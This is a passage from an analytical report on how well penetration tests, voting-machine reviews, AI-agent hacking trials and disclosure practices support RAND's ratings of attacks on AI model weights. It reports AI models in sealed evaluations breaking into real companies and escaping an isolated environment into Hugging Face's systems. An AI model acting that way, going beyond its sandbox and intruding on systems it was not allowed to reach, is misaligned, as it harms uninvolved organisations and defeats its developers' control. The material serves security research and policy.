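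Halderman in turn reads too much into CISA's advice when he argues that its call for quick mitigation contradicts MITRE's conclusion. A serious flaw is worth fixing quickly even if an attack is unlikely, and CISA did not estimate how likely one was.

The evidence supports MITRE's verdict well for attacks on single machines in a large election, but poorly for the attack through county computers. A fair rating for the county attack would depend on whether the attackers had inside help. It might be well above 1 on RAND's scale with willing insiders in several county offices, but could easily be 1 for outsiders with no help. None of the tests measured the chance of getting into a county's system, so the evidence does not support a more precise rating.

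### Why certification missed the flaws

Accredited laboratories had tested the ImageCast X repeatedly, and both Georgia and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission had certified it. The commission acknowledges the federal certification in *EAC Commissioners Issue Joint Statement on Released Report on Dominion ImageCast X* (2023). Halderman says the commission holds that none of the flaws he and Springall reported violates the requirements the device had to meet.

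The laboratories may have done exactly what the standard required. A laboratory that checks a machine against a list of requirements can pass it despite a serious flaw that the list does not cover, and attackers look for such flaws. Every system that California reviewed in 2007 already had state approval. Certification therefore did not predict whether a system would resist a small expert team with time and access.

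Dominion submitted a repaired version of its software for federal testing in October 2022, and the commission certified it in March 2023. Neither Halderman nor Springall had access to it, so they could not check whether the repairs worked. Georgia announced that it would not install the new version until after the 2024 presidential election.

Halderman wants federal certification to include rigorous penetration testing, and Senators Mark Warner and Susan Collins introduced a bill to require it. The idea was not new, since California's red teams had worked under a resolution of the federal committee that helps draft voting-system guidelines. How much such testing would reveal depends on how long the testers get. Two specialists needed about 12 person-weeks to find the flaws in the ImageCast X and turn them into working attacks, and a laboratory that allowed only a few days might have missed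 the worst of them.

Even a thorough test would show only what a skilled team can do once it has access, not whether an attacker could get that access or would take the risk. For AI developers, a security certificate for a server or a piece of software is weak evidence against rating an attack highly feasible, unless the certifier had skilled people try to break in. A report of serious flaws is also weak evidence for that rating if the testers were given a machine that a thief would first have to reach.

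## Penetration tests by AI agents and tests of AI developers

The voting-machine reviews took rare specialists weeks, and RAND assumed that such labour is scarce when it defined its attacker classes. If software can do the specialists' work for a few dollars an hour, a lone professional with an OC2 budget of $10,000 might be able to carry out attacks that used to take an OC3 team of ten.

RAND's experts gave their ratings no later than mid-2024, when AI models could do little of this work. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed on average fewer than 2 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. By April 2026 another model had completed all 32.

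### What cheap labour buys

At the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for a consultant, an OC2 budget of $10,000 pays for two weeks of work. One AI agent in a 2025 study cost about $18 an hour, so the same budget would pay for about 550 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. The roughly 170 person-weeks of an OC3 syndicate would cost about $124,000 at that rate, compared with $850,000 for consultants. That is still twelve times the OC2 ceiling, so a lower hourly rate does not by itself give a lone professional the capacity of a syndicate. An agent adds much more capacity if it has skills that its user lacks, or does in an hour what takes a person a day, so the cost of a completed attack is a better measure than the cost of an hour.

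Stronger attackers also have advantages that do not come from labour. A state can intercept communications and send people into a building, and an insider has a valid badge. AI agents provide none of these, so they should affect attacks through software and stolen credentials much more than attacks through bribery or hardware implants. RAND did not include exploiting software flaws, which agents now do well, among the seven attack vectors it expected to change very rapidly.

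### An agent against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 computers and other devices and was in use at the time. The professionals and the agents all started with a student's login. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

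The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs others working in parallel and a separate component checks their findings. They ran two versions for 16 hours and scored only the first ten hours.

| Tester | Overall rank | Flaws reported | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | |
| ARTEMIS with models from several companies | 2 | 11 | 9 | $59 |
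| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 6 | $18 |
| All ten professionals | | 71 | 69 | About $60 |

The $18-an-hour agent that the study's summary compares with a $60-an-hour professional came seventh. The agent that came second cost about $590 for ten hours of work, which is almost as much as the average American tester's salary for that time but less than the people in the study cost.

About 32 per cent of the two versions' reports were false alarms, compared with 3 per cent of the professionals'. In one case the agent reported logging in with a default password when the login had failed. A client has to pay someone to check such reports. A thief would also lose time on them, and each failed attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

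The ranking gave extra points for technically difficult attacks, although a thief would prefer easy ones. If it had counted only the severity of the flaws, the better version of ARTEMIS would still have come second. ARTEMIS therefore worked at about the level of a good professional, at least for ten hours on this network. Its exact rank means little because the comparison included only ten people and two ARTEMIS runs.

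The professionals' results are at least as informative about feasibility. Within at most a quarter of a working week each, all ten found at least one flaw that gave them administrator- or system-level access. But ten successes on one network do not give a success rate for other networks, especially as most of the testers found the same two flaws. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows that someone with a login could quickly find serious flaws on that network, but it provides very little evidence about whether the defenders would have stopped an attack.

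Existing agents did much worse than ARTEMIS. Two refused the task, one got stuck at the start, and the others ranked below most of the professionals. The software around a model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent, and none when it ran in a third system.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, found something similar when it had 18 models try to break into a live corporate network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack unaided, but a model ranked 15th matched it after the testers added attack software. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen uses the results to argue for faster investment in AI attack and defence, which the company sells. Still, both sets of results indicate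 that an attacker may not need the best model, and that testing a model with simple software can underestimate what it can do.

### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its two earlier ranges as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has initial access. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a harder range.

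| Range | Model | Successful runs | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Hardened, but nobody responding |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Hardened, but nobody responding |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Hardened, but nobody responding |

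GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find, which answers the objection that the designers of earlier ranges had made sure a solution existed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is presumably the time of the fastest run.

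The models succeeded in all twelve attempts, which rules out a success rate below about 74 per cent, but only for this one network. A faulty router setting also let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. The result therefore mainly shows what an intruder can do once past the perimeter, much like a bank test that continues after the testers are given a leg-up.

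The network had automated security software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the attacker out. At the water utility that CISA's red team attacked, staff isolated the first machines within 20 minutes. Defenders that fast would have had many chances to interrupt a 15-hour attack. But at the federal agency, the red team worked for five months without an effective response. Zero Energy is probably a fairly realistic model of an organisation like the agency, but not of one like the utility.

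Some other differences from a real network made the attack easier, and others made it harder. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the previous few months' software updates. The task also ended with administrative control, so the models did not have to copy out anything as large as a set of weights. But the network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten accounts and old password files that often helped CISA's red team.

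The price and time would fit within RAND's limits for an amateur (OC1), whose $1,000 budget would pay for five such runs. But an amateur could not simply have bought this attack, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. Those safeguards are less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

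AISI did not measure how much these models would help a human attacker, which matters most for moving abilities between classes. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial designed to measure how AI access affects less skilled attackers, in which 157 people attempted security challenges. The trial ended in January 2026, so it could not include any of the models in the table.

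The ratings are also going out of date quickly. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. But even at the slower rate it estimated in November 2025, one doubling every eight months, a rating from mid-2024 would be out of date.

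### Attacks on real companies

In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that hackers had used its coding tool in real attacks, not a test, on roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to The Decoder.

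This is one of the few real campaigns with even an approximate count of failures. If "a small number" means six or fewer, the attackers succeeded against at most 20 per cent of their targets, which scores 1 on RAND's scale. That would be low for a state-sponsored group, but many of the targets were probably better protected than RAND's average company, and Anthropic stopped the campaign. Anthropic could count only the attacks that used its own product, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check.

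The low rate of 10 per cent per target would still have been enough for an attacker who did not mind which organisations were breached, because thirty independent attempts have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. Cheap labour makes it easier to attack that many organisations at once.

In 2026, models also broke into real companies by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests meant to run in a sealed simulation. The test machines were mistakenly connected to the Internet, and Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case from January, which brought the total to seven test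 runs.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) states that the models used basic methods in most of these cases.

These cases are better evidence about ordinary defences than most of the tests described so far, because nobody had prepared the targets for a test, warned their staff or chosen them for their weaknesses. They do not give a breach rate. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing 141,006 runs, but that figure includes runs in which a model could have reached the Internet, whether or not it attacked a real system.

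In two of the cases, the models were not after any particular victim. One scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into a single company, and the other got into a company it had not known existed. In the most serious case, the model broke into a specific company, which it targeted because the company shared a name with the fictional target. A thief who wants a leading model's weights also has to break into a specific company, but that company is probably much better protected. The accidents are therefore strong evidence that an AI agent can find some organisation to break into, but only weak evidence that it could break into a leading AI developer.

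Criminals have since begun to use such tools more widely. In September 2026, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software repairs. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The centre added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that AI mainly made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, the evidence from real crime is stronger for an increase in the number of attempts than for attempts that once required a higher class of attacker.

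### What AI developers disclose about their own defences

AI developers publish a good deal about how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, includes tests of how well it finds new software flaws. These results show what the model could do as an attacker, but not how well Anthropic protects the model's weights.

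As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published the results of an outside test of the security of its model weights. There is no public account of a red team reaching a developer's weights, or of one trying and failing.

Some statements suggest that outside testing takes place. SpecterOps (2026), the security company that helped AISI build Zero Energy, lists OpenAI among the organisations where it has worked with red teams and defenders, but this does not establish that it tried to reach OpenAI's weights or succeeded. A developer that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" also implies that it has outside testers, because SL2 requires them. This is even weaker evidence, since readers have to infer the testing from the promise.

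Developers also disclose descriptions of their security designs. Anthropic says that its hacking tests run on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. If the separation works as described, a model that escaped from one of those tests could not have reached the weights that way. But the test machines were also supposed to have no Internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed that they did. An outside test would show whether the separation works in practice.

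One accident did test a barrier that a developer relied on. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is relevant to the last step of a weight theft, when a thief who has reached the weights has to get them out of a restricted environment. But it did not test the protection of weights themselves, which a developer may guard much more strictly than an environment built for experiments.

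Over two weeks in 2026, staff at AISI, which is a government institute and not an AI developer, used AI models to look for faulty settings in a copy of the institute's research platform. AISI reported that they found and fixed several real problems. The testers were insiders working with the platform's engineers, and finding these problems does not show whether an outsider could have broken in.

Developers could publish much more without helping an attacker. They could state how many people tried to reach the weights and for how many weeks, whether the team started with a login, whether the security staff knew about the test, and how far the team got. That would be enough for readers to place the team on RAND's scale and judge what its success or failure meant.

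In 2025 there was no general requirement to run such tests. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' security commitments as voluntary and their approaches as inconsistent. It outlines three possible systems of rules for the United States. The strictest, which would need a new law, includes penetration tests by independent government teams. The other two rely on regular audits by outside assessors. The report also suggests giving developers more access to government penetration testing on a voluntary basis. Any of these could improve security, but none would necessarily produce public results. British regulators have required banks to undergo penetration tests for years and still do not publish how often the testers succeed.

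## Which results become public and how that distorts the record

Like AI developers, most organisations that pay for a penetration test keep the results private. The results that do become public are not a random sample, because someone chose the target, set the limits of the test, and decided what to write down and what to release. Each of those decisions can make attacks look easier or harder than they are.

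### From commission to headline

The record is selective even before testing starts, because some organisations ask to be tested and others avoid it. CISA's two-week assessments cover only organisations that request one, and these may be more careful than average or simply more worried. GAO found that until about 2014, Pentagon weapon programmes tried to avoid security assessments, arguing that they had no security requirements to meet. Officials from some untested programmes still assured GAO that their systems were secure. More recently, DOT&E had too little data in its fiscal 2025 report to judge whether US Cyber Command's own set of cyber systems could keep working under attack.

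The client then decides what the testers may attack. In a test of one weapon, the testers had to leave out the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it. A client can also narrow the scope to look good. Some British public bodies must be tested before they can use a shared government network, and several have said their peers deliberately leave things out of the test because bad findings can bring penalties.

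Testers usually write reports to get holes repaired, and this purpose affects what they include. CISA's yearly charts show how often each technique worked but omit how often it failed. Lawyers may also change a report. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. Several lawyers said part of their job was to prevent security assessments that made a client look bad, because people suing the client after a breach could use them. One lawyer had told a security firm to leave a terrible assessment in draft. Such editing hides attackers' successes and makes attacks look harder than they are. The lawyers also thought security firms exaggerated many of their warnings to sell more services. If so, some of the lawyers' edits may have made the reports more accurate.

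The client or the state then decides what to release. DOT&E classifies its report on each command it assesses, and a court kept the report on Georgia's voting machines sealed for two years. Secrecy that covers successes and failures equally makes the record smaller without distorting it. The record can also shrink when fewer people produce it. According to Breaking Defense, GAO found that staff cuts at DOT&E limit the depth and breadth of its oversight, including of weapons the Pentagon is buying through faster procedures.

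Leaks are more clearly biased toward alarming results. Inspectors got past the screeners at American airports in 67 of 70 tests, and this became public because someone found it alarming enough to leak. If the screeners had caught 67 of the 70, leaking the result would hardly have been worth the risk.

Finally, journalists choose what to repeat. KPBS's *Cyber Tests Showed 'Nearly All' New Pentagon Weapons Vulnerable To Attack*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, mentioned that testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. It left out a test official's warning that such times are a poor measure of security. It also left out the weapon system that kept out remote users, which the trade publication CyberScoop did report. But it included the caveat that the testers had little time and could not attack contractors' systems, so the tests may have missed flaws.

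### A simple model of selection

Suppose that testers succeed in a share *p* of all tests. A success has a chance *s* of becoming public, and a failure has a chance *f*. The share of successes among the published tests is then:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If half of 1,000 tests succeed (*p* = 0.5), and one success in five becomes public (*s* = 0.2) but only one failure in fifty does (*f* = 0.02), the public sees 100 successes and 10 failures. Someone who knew only the published tests would put the breach rate at 100 out of 110, or 91 per cent. That is a 5 on RAND's scale, while the true rate of 50 per cent is a 3.

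The formula is easiest to run backwards with odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. Dividing the published odds by *s*/*f* gives the true odds. In the example, the published odds are 10 to 1 and a success is ten times as likely as a failure to become public, so the true odds are 1 to 1. Only the ratio of *s* to *f* matters, so the result is the same whether people publish a fifth of all successes or a thousandth, as long as they publish failures at a tenth of that rate.

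Nobody knows this ratio for security tests, and the estimate of the true breach rate depends heavily on it. The table shows what the true rate would be if 91 per cent of the published tests were successes.

| Chance of publishing a success, relative to a failure (*s*/*f*) | True breach rate | RAND score |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as likely | 98% | 5 |
| Equally likely | 91% | 5 |
| 4 times as likely | 71% | 4 |
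| 10 times as likely | 50% | 3 |
| 25 times as likely | 29% | 2 |
| 100 times as likely | 9% | 1 |

Knowing how many tests took place helps surprisingly little. If there were 1,000 tests and we have seen 100 successes and 10 failures, the other 890 could all have been failures or all successes, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 10 to 99 per cent.

Small biases also multiply. Suppose a success is twice as likely as a failure to get into a written report, twice as likely to be in a report that the client releases, and twice as likely to interest a journalist. A success is then eight times as likely as a failure to reach the newspapers, and if 20 per cent of all tests end in a breach, 67 per cent of those in the newspapers will. Biases can also offset each other, since lawyers who keep damaging results in draft lower that ratio, perhaps below one.

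Selective publication can heavily skew a small sample, such as CISA's covert campaigns. The red team took over the Windows domain in all three of the earlier published campaigns. If the true success rate were 20 per cent and CISA published every campaign, three successes in a row would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. If CISA were ten times as likely to publish a success as a failure, three published campaigns would all be successes 36 per cent of the time. The three cases alone cannot rule out a low success rate. CISA's remark that such access is "not unusual" in its work is better evidence against a low rate, because it covers the unpublished campaigns too.

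Selective publication distorts a high rate less when the count is nearly complete. Positive Technologies reported that its testers got into 93 per cent of companies in 2020–2021, but it included only clients who agreed to publication. Clients whose defences failed were probably less willing to agree, in which case the true rate was higher. Even if they were twice as willing as the other clients, the true rate would have been 87 per cent, which is still high.

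The formula corrects only for selective publication. If the organisations tested are unusually weak, *p* will be too high an estimate for other organisations, even if every result becomes public.

### How the rules hold testers back

Tests can also understate what a real attacker could do, most obviously because they are short. Suppose a team has a 20 per cent chance of getting in during a two-week test. If every further two weeks offered the same chance, an attacker who kept going for half a year would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in (1 − 0.8¹³). That is probably too high, because attackers try the easiest routes first and defenders have more time to notice them. But even if the chance fell to 10 per cent after the first two weeks, the attacker would have a 77 per cent chance over the half-year. An attack that scores 1 or 2 in a short test could therefore score 4 for a patient attacker.

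Testers also have to avoid causing harm. In GAO's review of weapon tests, one team had to stop for safety reasons after only scanning a system, which is one of the first steps in an attack. An enemy would have continued, and might have wanted the disruption. Security concerns kept another team from using classified networks to attack a weapon. GAO also notes that testers with little time look for the easiest way in, so they leave many other weaknesses undiscovered.

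Testers may not bribe or threaten anyone, so their reports record neither successes nor failures of these methods. The absence of published red-team reports about bribed administrators is therefore no evidence that bribery is difficult.

Secrecy can also weaken the simulated attacks. In 2023, DOT&E said the most sensitive intelligence about foreign hackers is so highly classified that its assessment teams cannot fully copy the hackers' methods. In 2019, it had described a "widening gap" between the Pentagon's red teams and foreign states' hackers.

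### What testers have that thieves lack

Other conditions make a test easier than a real attack. Testers have legal permission and do not normally fear arrest, although the two who broke into an Iowa courthouse were jailed. Testers often receive a login, a connection to the internal network or the system's source code, and they may also have help from inside, as CISA's red team did.

Freedom from arrest calms a team's nerves and also lets it try again after getting caught. Suppose that each attempt to enter a building has a 30 per cent chance of success, a 50 per cent chance of capture and a 20 per cent chance of failing unnoticed. A tester with a letter of authorisation who makes up to three attempts, even after being caught, succeeds 66 per cent of the time. A burglar who makes up to three attempts but has to stop when caught succeeds 37 per cent of the time. The tester's result would score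 4 and the burglar's 2, although the building and the skills are the same. The burglar might also decide the odds are too poor to try, which would lower the score further because RAND's ratings include willingness.

Whether tests overstate or understate the danger depends on the attack. State hackers who stay in their own country have little reason to fear arrest, so a tester's legal protection gives little advantage over them, while the limits on the tester's time and methods are a large disadvantage. Tests therefore probably understate what these hackers can do. When criminals have to enter a building in person, the tester's advantages probably matter more, and a high success rate in tests may make the building look less secure than it is.

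### Research on publication bias

No study appears to have measured *s* and *f* for red-team reports, but there is evidence from neighbouring fields. The most careful measurement is in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020), which covers 431 statistical tests from experiments on how people behave when they use security technology.

Small studies give imprecise results, but if researchers published all of them, the results would scatter evenly around the true value. Groß found that the less precise studies tended to report larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.35 across 47 papers, probably because small studies that found no significant effect mostly went unpublished. Researchers also made some results look firmer than they were. Of the 431 tests, 54 per cent were statistically significant, but only 38 per cent remained so after a correction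 for the number of tests in each study.

The correlation could also arise without bias, because researchers who expect a large effect can sensibly use a small sample. Groß thinks this unlikely because the field has few reliable earlier estimates on which to base such expectations. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, since researchers also plan studies around hunches. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) used the same sample of studies to estimate how often positive results are false.

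Research on tools has a similar problem. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of automated methods for finding flaws, acknowledges that researchers are more likely to publish a tool if it improves on earlier ones. Companies that study their own products have an even stronger motive to be selective. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of which security measures prevent real incidents, warns that a vendor is unlikely to release a study showing that its product does not work. The review also describes a "searchlight effect", in which researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, anyone can scan a company's Internet-facing machines, but researchers need the company's cooperation to examine its internal defences.

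None of this gives a value of *s*/*f* for the formula. Still, red-team reports have two features that Groß associates with inflated results: small samples and an audience that prefers striking findings. The fastest break-ins are probably the least representative. GAO chose the nine-second password and the one-hour intrusion as illustrations from many test reports, and an average time would have been longer and less striking.

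### Whether tests resemble real intrusions

The techniques used in tests resemble those of real attackers. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a hacking contest in which participants tried to attack a simulated company without setting off its intrusion alarms. The researchers compared the participants' techniques with an official list of those used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has attacked American infrastructure. The participants described using 19 of these techniques in their written accounts, and the researchers could confirm nine of them in the network's records. Some of the group's methods, such as researching the victim organisation beforehand, could not appear in the contest.

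This is good evidence that testers and real attackers use the same methods, but the overlap doesn't show how often those methods work. A contest team may also use a technique once, while a real group uses it against a hundred companies.

Insurance claims, which reflect real losses, seem at first to conflict with the test results. CISA's testers usually got in with valid accounts or phishing, not through flaws in public-facing applications. But in the studies that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviewed, the best predictors of real incidents were how much of a company's system attackers could reach and how quickly the company installed software updates. In one insurance broker's data, companies that "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded services, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Multifactor authentication, which guards against stolen passwords,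 had the smallest effect of the measures in that study.

Part of the disagreement is probably an artefact. Hardening a system often includes replacing default passwords, so hardening, the insurers' strongest predictor, may partly reflect the testers' most common way in. Insurers also rely heavily on outside scans, which can detect an outdated server but not an old password on a shared drive. A company that is slow to install updates is probably careless in other ways too, and that other carelessness may be what leads to its claims. But some of the difference may be real. A criminal group can scan the whole Internet for one newly discovered flaw and attack whoever has it, while a tester has a week to get into one particular organisation. A thief who wants a particular developer's weights is in a position closer to the tester's.

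### Ways to get a fairer record

The easiest remedy is to publish failures along with successes. Testers already know what they tried, although they would have to record dead ends more carefully. For each technique on its chart, CISA could add how many organisations the team tried it on and how many it worked on. DISA counted its failed attacks in the 1990s, so this needs no new technology. Complete counts make *s* and *f* equal within a programme, but they do not correct for who volunteered.

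Registering tests in advance would show how many results are missing. Medical researchers in many countries have to register a drug trial before it begins, so outsiders can see which trials never published results. A register of security tests could record the team's size, time, starting access and goal before the test, and the outcome afterwards. If results were published for 90 of 100 registered tests, and 45 of those 90 succeeded, the success rate for all 100 would be between 45 and 55 per cent, depending on the other ten. A regulator could keep each entry sealed until the test was over to avoid warning the defenders.

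*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends a stricter version for adversary emulation. The team writes down the whole sequence of attacks first, carries it out identically against each set of defences, and then scores what the defences detected. This makes results comparable, but a team following a script cannot improvise the way CISA's red team did whenever its first way in failed. For exercises that allow improvisation, it would be better to register only the goal and the resources.

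Companies that will not reveal their own results could still contribute them to a total. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, used SCRAM, an MIT system that adds up encrypted figures without revealing any company's entry. Twenty-five American firms with combined revenues of $23 billion supplied data on their defences, incidents that cost them more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, and which of 22 security measures had failed. The same method could add up how many red-team tests the firms had commissioned and how many had succeeded.

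The firms rated their own defences, and because the entries were private, the researchers could not check them individually for mistakes. A total is also meaningless if one firm counts a clicked link as a success and another counts only a stolen file. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* notes that vague agreements about what a test should cover already make results hard to compare. A common reporting form would help. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) sets one out for tests of financial firms.

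Insurers' data are useful because they cover real attackers, who are free to bribe and threaten. But the data do not show how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the attacks that fail. One insurer in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reported a claims frequency of 0.12 per cent, while Positive Technologies' testers got into 96 per cent of their clients in 2021–2022. Both figures can be right, since most insured companies have probably never had a team of professionals attack them for five days, and not every break-in leads to a claim.

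Claims are also hard to interpret, because simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious, as Woods and Böhme show in *SoK*. Banks, for instance, buy the best defences and still get attacked often, because they have money. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* nevertheless recommends judging cybersecurity by the harm that incidents cause, since policy now relies too much on anecdote and incomplete data. That is sensible for ransomware, which causes thousands of measurable losses, but it would not work for model weights. No theft of weights had been confirmed as of December 2025, and a thief who copied them quietly might cause no insured loss.

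### Secrecy and liability

The main objection to publishing more, that it would help attackers, certainly applies to descriptions of unrepaired holes, but a yearly count released after the repairs reveals very little. GAO published DISA's totals in 1996, and the NRC reports every year how many mock attacks on nuclear plants the guards failed to handle.

The objection is stronger for AI developers, because few of them have leading models. If a yearly total showed that testers had reached the weights at three developers out of four, a thief would know that most of them were vulnerable. Pooling results over several years or including other companies with valuable secrets would reduce the risk. Developers could also give the counts only to a government body. Officials and cleared experts could then check the developers' ratings, but no one else could.

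Publication could also corrupt the tests. A company that fears an embarrassing result has a reason to order a short test of its strongest systems, as some British public bodies reportedly do. Publishing the team's size, time and scope with the result would help readers recognise an easy test. A regulator could also choose the targets itself.

Companies also worry that a test report may end up in court. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, American courts rarely treat security tests from before a breach as confidential. If a company fixes only some of the flaws in a report and hackers then exploit one of the others, the report becomes evidence of negligence. Most of their interviewees still thought the benefits of testing far outweigh this risk, though some lawyers feared that the risk deters thorough tests. Liability therefore seems to affect what testers write more than whether companies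 hire them.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose that material from breach investigations be confidential whether or not a lawyer hired the investigators, and that the company in return be required to disclose specific evidence about the attack. Lawmakers could treat tests the same way, protecting the detailed report but requiring the company to state what the team attempted and how far it got.

JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* doubts that cybersecurity deserves its own legal privilege, since companies face the same uncertainty about many other kinds of document and a new privilege might create more confusion than it removes. It is more favourable to a general rule that would let companies share investigative reports with government agencies without losing legal protection. Such a rule would be enough for a confidential register or a pooled count, because neither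 requires a company to publish its own report.

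## Comparing the test results with the ratings, vector by vector

RAND's table contains 190 scores, one for each combination of 38 attack vectors and five classes of attacker. The published tests described so far provide more than isolated cases for only nine vectors, and no evidence for 23. The tests are most useful for OC1 to OC3, because very few have come close to a state operation.

In the two tables below, the verdict "supports" means that a comparable team's results fit the score, and "undercuts" means that they suggest a different one. Every verdict is provisional because testers' successes are probably more likely to become public than their failures.

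### Passwords, phishing and software flaws

The first table covers the 15 vectors in RAND's four digital categories.

| Attack vector | Score for OC1 / OC2 / OC3 | Best matching tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws that an update would fix | 3 / 4 / 4 | CISA's two-week assessments and covert campaigns | Undercuts OC2 for entry from outside; supports use inside a network |
| Known flaws without a complete fix | 2 / 2 / 3 | None that count them separately | No evidence |
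| Finding and using single unknown flaws | 1 / 2 / 4 | Voting machine reviews | Supports OC3 for finding flaws |
| A large stock of unknown flaws | 1 / 1 / 2 | None | No evidence |
| Social engineering | 3 / 4 / 5 | CISA's 2019 assessments and covert campaigns | Fits OC3; OC2 may be slightly high |
| Password guessing and cracking | 2 / 2 / 3 | Coast Guard assessments, CISA's covert campaigns | Too low for neglected networks, too high for careful ones |
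| Exposed credentials | 3 / 3 / 4 | CISA's covert campaigns, CBEST | Supports |
| Expanding access from a foothold | 2 / 3 / 5 | CISA's covert campaigns, Positive Technologies | Supports OC3 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 / 1 / 2 | One covert campaign | One case, hard to classify |
| Deliberate backdoors in access control | 1 / 1 / 1 | None | No evidence |
| Code flaws in access control | 1 / 1 / 2 | None that count them separately | No evidence |
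| Secrets that undermine a protocol | 1 / 1 / 2 | None | No evidence |
| Faulty settings | 2 / 2 / 3 | Rapid7, CISA | Undercuts; probably too low |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 / 2 / 3 | Washington, D.C., voting trial | One case in support |
| Weaker alternative ways to log in | 1 / 1 / 2 | CBEST, Eligible Receiver | Undercuts weakly; may be too low |

The best-supported score is the 5 for OC3 at expanding access. In its three earlier campaigns, CISA's red team started from outside and took over the Windows domain every time. RAND's scores include the attacker's ability to carry out any prerequisite attack, so a test that starts inside, like the UK institute's Zero Energy range, measures only part of what this score covers. Still, AI agents can do the inside part for $168, which is a reason to think the 2 for OC1 and the 3 for OC2 are now too low.

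The ratings and the test results differ most on outdated software. RAND gives OC2 a 4, meaning a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. CISA's assessors, who had about as much labour as a lone professional, succeeded through flaws in public-facing applications at no more than 3 to 22 per cent of organisations, depending on the year.

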